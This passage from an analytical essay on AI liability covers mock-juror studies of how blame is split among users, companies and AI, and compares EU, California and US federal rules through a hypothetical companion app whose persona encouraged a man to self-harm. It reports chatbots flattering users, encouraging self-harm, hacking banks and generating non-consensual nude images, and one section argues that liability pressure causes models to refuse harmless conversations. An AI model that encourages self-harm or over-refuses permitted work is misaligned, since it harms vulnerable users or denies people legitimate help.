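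Carro and Lagnado then added a developer. In one version, the developer found in testing that the system could attack banks and released it anyway; in another, it never ran the tests. Participants blamed the developer about equally in both. This goes against Michael Zimmerman's strict view of culpable ignorance, on which it matters a great deal whether the developer knew what it was risking. However, the user asked for hacking in the first version and only for money in the second, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the developer's knowledge.

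Adding the developer lowered the user's scores but hardly changed the AI's. The researchers also tried describing the AI as two pieces of software, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. With that description, the blame score for a user who had asked only for money was 28 instead of 50, although his actions were the same. The two scores come from separate groups of volunteers, so part of the gap may reflect who took part. Even so, people seem to treat blame somewhat as if there were a fixed amount to share out, which Alex Kaiserman warns against.

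American courts can't assign fault to software, so it matters how people reassign the AI's share. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault among a victim, a user, a deployer and its AI system. In one case, an author emails his unpublished novel to a friend, who uploads it to a chatbot for feedback. The chatbot's company trains its model on the upload, strangers extract long passages, and the author loses a $100,000 book deal.

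Three participants first gave the same answer, assigning 10 per cent of the blame to the author, 40 to the company, 35 to the friend and 15 to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot bear fault. One participant moved all 15 points to the company. Another kept the proportions between the other three, which gave the author 12, the company 47 and the friend 41. The third gave the author 25, the company 30 and the friend 45, so the company's share fell. If a court deducted the author's share from his compensation, the third participant's change would reduce it from $90,000 to $75,000.

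Just over a third of the participants blamed the AI in at least one case. In 73 per cent of the judgments that blamed the AI, participants later shifted some of its share to the victim or the user, which Nguyen and colleagues call "blame leakage". The figure drops to 27 per cent if we exclude people who merely kept the old proportions, as the second juror did. It would be a mistake to call all blame leakage unfair, because that assumes the deployer should have taken on the AI's entire share. The researchers use that assumption as a benchmark but don't endorse it.

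None of these experiments varies how a conversation escalates, and no published experiment appears to have done so by early December 2026. Participants read a short story or a single exchange that already contains the harmful step. In Carro and Lagnado's cases, either the user or the AI chose hacking, whereas in an escalating conversation the choice can be spread over twenty messages. Researchers could use the invented companion app conversation to test the effect of escalation. They could keep the sixth reply fixed, vary whether the idea of going to the manager's house first appears in the man's messages or the model's, and show some participants the whole conversation and others only the end. Participants who see only the end might well blame the man more, because he asks the last question.

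### The moral crumple zone

Investigators and reporters had to decide whom to blame for the failures of automated systems long before people argued about chatbots. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) examines several well-known accidents and their press coverage. One was the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and left a confused crew to fly the plane. Automation had taken over much of the flying over the decades, but the pilots had remained responsible. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who gets the blame for a system over which they had limited control. The front of a car crumples to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography.

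Companies' notices sometimes treat a chatbot's user as its operator. ChatGPT, for example, displays a notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) argue in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* that such notices move the burden of checking onto users while the design encourages them to trust the answers. They add that public attention is limited, so criticism of individual users crowds out demands for better products. One of Shi and colleagues' participants said a disclaimer put the company in a "grey area", which is slight evidence that such notices can protect companies from blame.

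Yet the experiments don't show users routinely absorbing the blame. Petersen and Almor's students blamed the company much more than the patients, and Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI more than a user who had asked only for money. *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (2024) compares ordinary drivers and soldiers with people who hand the same work to autonomous machines. Participants shifted blame from the humans to others as the humans became less involved in the harm or less aware of the programming behind it. A strong version of Elish's idea would predict that the blame stays with the humans.

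The evidence still supports a weaker version of the claim. Participants gave the user who asked only for money a score of 50 out of 100, which is high for an innocent request, unless they thought it reckless to give an AI system such an open-ended task. The leakage in the mock-jury experiment fits the claim better, because it begins when people learn that the machine can't take the blame. Experiments on cars that hand control to a human driver at a bad moment also support it. People eligible for jury service put more fault on the driver than on the machine or its maker, but split the fault equally when one human hands over to another.

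We need to know how much control someone had, as well as how much blame they got, to show that they are a crumple zone. A pilot has years of training and is paid to supervise the autopilot, whereas nobody trained or paid Stein-Erik Soelberg to supervise ChatGPT, and by the end he could hardly judge what it told him. But an adult who knowingly lies to get past a sound safeguard has real control over that step, so blaming him for it isn't a misattribution.

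### What common opinion can settle

These findings help predict how juries and the public will react. They also bear directly on parts of the law. California's consumer-expectation test depends on what ordinary users expect of a product, and Hart and Honoré argued that legal ideas of causation grow out of everyday ones. But mock jurors read a paragraph or two, hear no witnesses and don't deliberate, whereas in real trials lawyers on both sides choose their words with care.

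The wording used to describe an AI's error may have only a limited effect on how responsible people hold the company. Petersen and Almor told half their students that Dr. A.I. "made an error" and the other half that a recommendation "was generated by" it. They report that the first wording reduced the company's responsibility, but only in a statistical model that adjusts for experience with AI. In the unadjusted averages, students rated the company slightly more responsible with that wording, 72 against 69.

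Legal thresholds also had little effect. In their last round, Nguyen and colleagues taught some participants rules under which a small change in fault greatly changes the payment, and showed them the resulting payment as they typed. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed a threshold. In one, a participant cut the victim's share from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough to preserve the claim, and gave the same reasons as before.

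Agreement on how to divide blame doesn't show that the division is fair unless we have some other reason to think that people judge such cases well. An argument for trusting the majority goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time. Following the majority can therefore amplify people's errors as well as their good judgment, including errors from a shared bias against the human nearest to the machine.

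John Rawls gives common judgments a more modest role in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He starts from *considered* judgments, which people make calmly, with adequate information and nothing to gain, and then adjusts principles and judgments to each other until they fit. On this approach, people's refusal to excuse a careless Robin deserves some weight, because it appeared in several countries and a good principle supports it. People also blame a user less when the AI is two pieces of software instead of one, but this difference deserves no weight because the user's conduct is the same.

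Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, hold that AI systems can't be responsible for anything, but suggest treating people's anger at them as a clue to what failed. If people complain that they don't understand what a system did, its makers may have explained it badly. If people say they couldn't stop it, the company may have taken too much control away from them. This gives investigators only a starting point, because people may blame what they can see and miss a decision made at headquarters.

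Evidence of a common pattern in how people assign blame can be a reason to change the law to limit the damage. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint liability for those who carelessly deploy or use generative AI, which would protect a victim when jurors shift some of the AI's share of the blame to a user who has no money. It wouldn't help when the blame shifts to the victim alone, as it did in 23 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI.

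## Laws that assign duties before harm occurs

Juries divide fault after harm has happened, but legislators can decide beforehand what precautions companies must take or who will pay if something goes wrong. The European Union and California have done some of both for AI, and a bill in the US Senate would set liability rules for the whole country.

These laws can treat the same facts very differently. In a hypothetical case, a firm with six employees builds a companion app on a model rented from a large developer and sells it in Vienna and Los Angeles. The firm writes a persona that always takes the user's side, and it adds no check for self-harm. Over several evenings, a 34-year-old man steers the persona into encouraging him to hurt himself. He does, and survives with a permanent injury and diagnosed depression.

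Each law has its own names for the three parties:

| Party | EU product liability directive | EU AI Act | California's SB 243 | AI LEAD Act (US bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Maker of a component | Provider of a general-purpose model | None | Developer |
| Six-person firm | Manufacturer | Provider of an AI system | Operator | Deployer, perhaps also developer |
| The man | Injured person | None | User | Deployer |

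### Liability without fault in Europe

The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law, counts software as a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet. OpenAI's argument in San Francisco that ChatGPT is a service would therefore be of little use in the EU.

The firm is the app's manufacturer because it sells the app under its own name, and the rented model is a component. If a defect in the model makes the app defective, the man can claim his whole loss from either company, and national law determines how much that company can recover from the other. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the app's design or the firm's instructions. So the firm alone is liable if the model encourages self-harm only when a persona tells it to agree with everything, but both are liable if it does so under most personas.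 American courts also consider what a component's supplier contributed, as in Sewell Setzer's case.

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider its foreseeable use, including misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". People in distress will foreseeably confide in a companion app, and some will push it towards dark subjects. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

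The man's biggest difficulty is that, under the directive's preamble, information, such as e-books and media files, is not a product. In *VI v Krone* (2021), a case under the old law, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours when it meant minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The firm could argue that its chatbot also only gave bad advice. But under the same preamble, a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. Unlike a newspaper, which prints the same words for everyone, the app composed its replies to a man who was getting worse. He would do best to argue that the missing safeguard made the app defective, and to use the replies as evidence.

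The rules on proof make his case much easier. Once he has made a plausible claim, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, and if they refuse, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effects excessively hard to prove, he only has to show that they are likely, and he doesn't have to explain how the model works. Such rules would help Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate, whose lawyers say OpenAI has declined to provide his full chat history. The companies can still rebut the presumption, for instance with evidence that the claimant's illness would have taken the same course without the app.

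His own fault can reduce or eliminate the compensation. Steering a character while in crisis seems a weak kind of fault, but the directive leaves that judgement to national courts. If the app had encouraged him to attack a neighbour, the companies could not reduce what they owed the neighbour by pointing to his fault, because he would be a third party to the neighbour's claim. Under this rule, the victims of the Tesla crash in Key Largo could have claimed all their compensation from Tesla instead of only a third of it.

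The directive covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, so the man's depression counts but ordinary distress would not. Breaches of privacy do not count by themselves, so a woman whom Grok had undressed in a picture would need a diagnosis to claim under the directive, or would have to rely on another law. The directive also excludes financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses.

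The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 directive still governs older products, and it does not make clear whether software is a product. An app from 2025 can come under the new rules if an update changes it substantially, because the changed version counts as a new product. Replacing the app's AI model might count as a substantial change, but a company that foresaw the replacement in its first risk assessment could argue that it does not.

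Member states also have to write the directive into their own law. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. People generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so the man in Vienna may have to rely on the old rules until Austria acts.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, mainly creates duties that regulators enforce. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines a provider as one who develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name. A deployer uses a system under their own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. The six-person firm is therefore a provider, although most Americans would call it a deployer. A clinic that used the app with its patients would be a deployer.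 The man is neither, and the Austrian regulator RTR notes that users are not among the Act's "actors".

Since 2 August 2026 the firm has had to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. COBALT, a law firm, says the recent amendments left the date of this and other transparency duties unchanged. The duty costs little to meet but probably does little to protect users, since a similar label did not significantly weaken the effect of flattery in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

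A ban on harmful manipulation could reach further. It has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. *Article 5* covers systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to impair people's ability to make an informed decision and so distort their behaviour, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says that the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate, which is hard to reconcile with the word "purposefully". The best reading may be that a company must have chosen the technique but need not have intended to distort behaviour.

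On that reading, a persona that pleads with users not to leave, or tells them that nobody else understands them, could break the law. The firm's persona, however, only agrees with people. It is doubtful whether agreement is a manipulative technique, and the firm would also argue that the man was steering the character. A separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social situation might protect him if his depression counted as a disability and the firm had exploited it.

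The Act's heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties until December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. A companion app would not normally be high-risk, but it could be if it inferred the man's mood from his voice, because the Act treats emotion recognition from biometric data as high-risk. Inferring his mood from the content of his messages would not count as biometric emotion recognition.

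The AI Act requires the model's developer to tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including risks to public health. A pattern of encouraging self-harm might be such a risk, but one man's conversation would not be. So if the firm labels its text-based app properly and avoids manipulation, the Act gives neither company a specific duty to notice that he is in crisis.

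The EU has a much more precise rule for sexual images. From 2 December 2026, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if it intends its system for this purpose, or if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using the system for that purpose. Someone at home who uses AI to make a nude image from a neighbour's photo is not a deployer, so only other laws, such as criminal law, can apply.

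A similar rule for companion apps would fill much of the gap in the man's case. It would require companies to guard against encouragement that testers can foresee and reproduce, but would not make them responsible for every reply that goes wrong.

Any fine would go to the state, so the man would have to seek compensation under the product liability directive or national law. A breach of mandatory safety rules can help his claim under the directive by creating a presumption that the product was defective. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right said the AI Act was enough. The centre-right's answer is unconvincing on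 compensation, but the product liability directive already covers the man's injuries. The main reasons for another law are therefore harms the directive leaves out, such as breaches of privacy, and carelessness by organisations that use AI but don't make it.

### California's two statutes

If the man lives in Los Angeles, a California law called AB 316 stops both companies from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law's text, as reproduced by GovBuddy, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument in 2024, when it understood Air Canada to be suggesting that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

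AB 316 creates no duty and makes nobody liable. The companies can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that other people were at fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists "adversarial inputs" as one cause of serious errors in automated systems, so the legislators knew that users can cause such errors. Another California Legislature analysis restates the old rule that people are responsible for injuries they carelessly bring on themselves.

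The law therefore changes less than it first seems to. A company cannot tell the jury that the model acted by itself, but it can still say that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do, which is nearly the same argument. However, it must now support that argument with evidence about its testing and what was known at the time. AB 316 also gives lawyers one less reason to invite jurors to put part of the blame on the AI, as some mock jurors wanted to do.

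SB 243, formally the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), does create duties. It took effect on the same day and applies to operators, meaning those who make a companion chatbot available to users in California. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims warns that it may also cover some chatbots that are not purely social. According to AGORA's summary, *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, an operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might reasonably think otherwise, and must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know are minors to take a break.

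The six-person firm had no protocol, so it broke SB 243 as soon as it launched in California. If the man was injured as a result, he can sue for his actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. He would have to show that a protocol would probably have made a difference. The developer owes him nothing under SB 243, because it supplied a model and did not offer the companion to the public.

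Suppose instead that the firm had a sensible protocol and the man got around it. The law requires operators to maintain a protocol but does not clearly require it to work every time, so the firm may have complied. The man would then have only ordinary claims for negligence or a defective product. That seems fair if the firm tested the protocol in long conversations, but an untested protocol should not be enough to comply.

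From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to the California Legislature's copy of the bill. The reports must include their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts and the number of times they referred users to crisis services. Like the count of referrals that OpenAI cited in Adam Raine's case, that number doesn't show what a chatbot writes after the referral, so the state would learn more from tests that do.

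The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) notes that New York passed a companion-chatbot law a few months before California. Like California's law, it requires a protocol for suicidal thoughts. It also requires reminders every three hours that the companion is not human, for adults as well as children. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB243* lists further California proposals, including SB 867, on toys that contain companion chatbots.

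None of these laws requires the firm to alert anyone outside the conversation, so they leave the duty to warn to the courts.

### A federal bill that starts with the developer

US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* on 29 September 2025. It is not law, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists it only as introduced. According to a summary from the US Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill would make companies pay for harm rather than prescribe how they must develop AI.

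Under the bill, the man could sue the developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect. To prove careless design, he would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. An obvious example is a model trained to stop agreeing when a user talks about hurting himself. The developer could not defend itself by saying the behaviour was unexpected, because the bill counts unexpected behaviours as part of the design.

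The firm faces much less liability under the bill, because a deployer is liable only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. Writing a persona is probably neither, since a developer that rents out a general model expects its customers to write personas. A court would then have to dismiss the firm from the case if the firm asked, as long as the developer was a party and could pay. If the developer was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the firm would be liable in its place.

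This protects the man if a defendant cannot pay, but it can release the company that made the mistake. If the persona caused the harm, the firm that wrote it could leave the case while the developer stayed. A court could avoid this by treating the firm as a developer too, because the firm designed the app, which is itself an AI system. The bill should settle whether the firm counts as a developer.

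The man is also a deployer under the bill, because the definition includes people who use AI for themselves. If he hurt someone else by intentionally misusing the app, he could be liable like a developer. The bill has no rule about reducing his compensation for his own injury. State rules on comparative fault would presumably still apply, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

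### Giving the duty to whoever can prevent harm most cheaply

One way to choose between these approaches is Calabresi's principle that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could avoid it most cheaply.

Suppose 500 companion apps use the same model, and each year 40 of their users seriously injure themselves after the model encourages them to. At an average loss of $500,000, the injuries cost $20 million. The developer could prevent 20 of them, worth $10 million, by spending $4 million on training the model for long conversations. The 500 firms could prevent the same 20 injuries with filters costing $30,000 each, for a total of $15 million. The developer should therefore train the model.

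Another ten injuries happen in 50 apps whose personas forbid the model to break character. Each app's firm can rewrite and test its persona for $5,000, so together the firms can prevent $5 million of harm for $250,000. The developer would have to inspect every persona and every later change, so this duty should fall on the firms. The last ten users give the model a convincing false reason for their questions, and the companies could stop them only by also refusing many honest people.

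The principle works well when lawmakers apply it to each precaution separately, but badly when they look for one responsible party per accident, as the AI LEAD Act tends to. SB 243 has the opposite weakness because it makes the operator solely responsible for preventing self-harm content, even when better training would prevent it more cheaply. The EU directive gives both companies a reason to act but leaves them to work out who should do what.

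Often nobody knows what accidents really cost or what it would cost to avoid them. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed placing liability on the party best able to compare the two costs and act on the comparison. For chatbots, that is usually a company, because it can study thousands of conversations while each user sees only their own.

Lawmakers have to decide what people are entitled to do before they compare the costs of preventing harm. A woman has every right to post a photograph of herself, even though never posting one would cost her no money and would prevent Grok from digitally undressing her.

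### Users' freedom and small firms

Liability can push companies towards making models that refuse too much. Suppose the developer's $4 million of training prevents $10 million of harm, but also makes the model break off a million harmless conversations a year, each worth $10 to the user. The total cost is then $14 million, more than the harm prevented. The developer might still choose the training, because it would have to pay damages to injured users but wouldn't have to compensate users for the lost conversations.

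This is a good reason to prefer precautions that let the conversation continue. The model could stop agreeing with the man's plan, mention a crisis service and keep talking. An adult who wants to discuss years of depression would lose very little, but a novelist who needs a cruel character would lose more, and a broad ban on "self-harm content" could cover her work. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by applying the duty to encouragement addressed to the user, although fiction can gradually turn into advice, as in the invented story about the warehouse worker.

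Small firms have a different complaint, which is that compliance costs them more per user. If a protocol, testing and annual reports cost $60,000 a year, a firm with 2,000 users pays $30 per user, while a company with two million pays three cents. Such rules may drive small firms out and leave the market to the largest companies.

A six-person firm can hurt a user as badly as a large one. If small firms were exempt from safety duties, large developers could also leave the riskiest products to companies with no money to pay damages. It makes more sense to reduce small firms' paperwork than to waive the safeguards. The European Parliament and Council's amendments let smaller companies supply simplified documentation for high-risk systems. Developers could also help by including a tested crisis filter with the model, so that 500 firms don't each have to build one.

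### Models that nobody can recall

If the firm downloads an open-weight model, the developer can no longer monitor conversations, update the firm's copy or end the firm's access. Before release, the developer can still train and test the model for long conversations more cheaply than anyone else, because otherwise every firm would have to repeat the work. After release, only the firm can monitor users or withdraw the app.

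Under the EU directive, a company that can still update its product remains liable for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply necessary ones. A developer that can no longer update its product can defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose later. A firm that retrains a model in a way that substantially changes its risks becomes a manufacturer of the modified version.

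The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the firm built its app on such a model, the man could sue the firm but not the model's developer. Many open-weight licences restrict how people may use a model, so those models may not qualify as free and open-source. Courts will also have to decide whether a large company that gives away a model to attract business is acting commercially. The AI Act's exemption is narrower because, as the law firm Freshfields notes, it does not cover prohibited practices, high-risk systems or certain systems subject to transparency requirements.

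Under the AI LEAD Act, a change to a model counts as a substantial modification only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. Open licences usually authorise any change. A firm that removed an openly licensed model's safeguards might therefore escape liability as a deployer, while the developer might lose a defence against strict liability for something it could not stop. The bill would work better if it separated permission to change a model from responsibility for the change.

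Most small firms that adopt an open-weight model do so to save money, as Character.AI did, and have no reason to make it more dangerous. They would benefit from required safeguards that survive ordinary use, and from a published account of which ones fail after retraining. Some people argue that it is pointless to require safeguards that anyone with modest skill can remove, and this objection is strong in the case of determined misusers.

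The man could also download the model, write his own persona and talk to it on his own computer. No firm would be involved in the conversation, and the developer would not know he existed. The developer might still be liable if it had released a dangerous model commercially, but nobody would have a duty to interrupt the conversation, because nobody else could see it.
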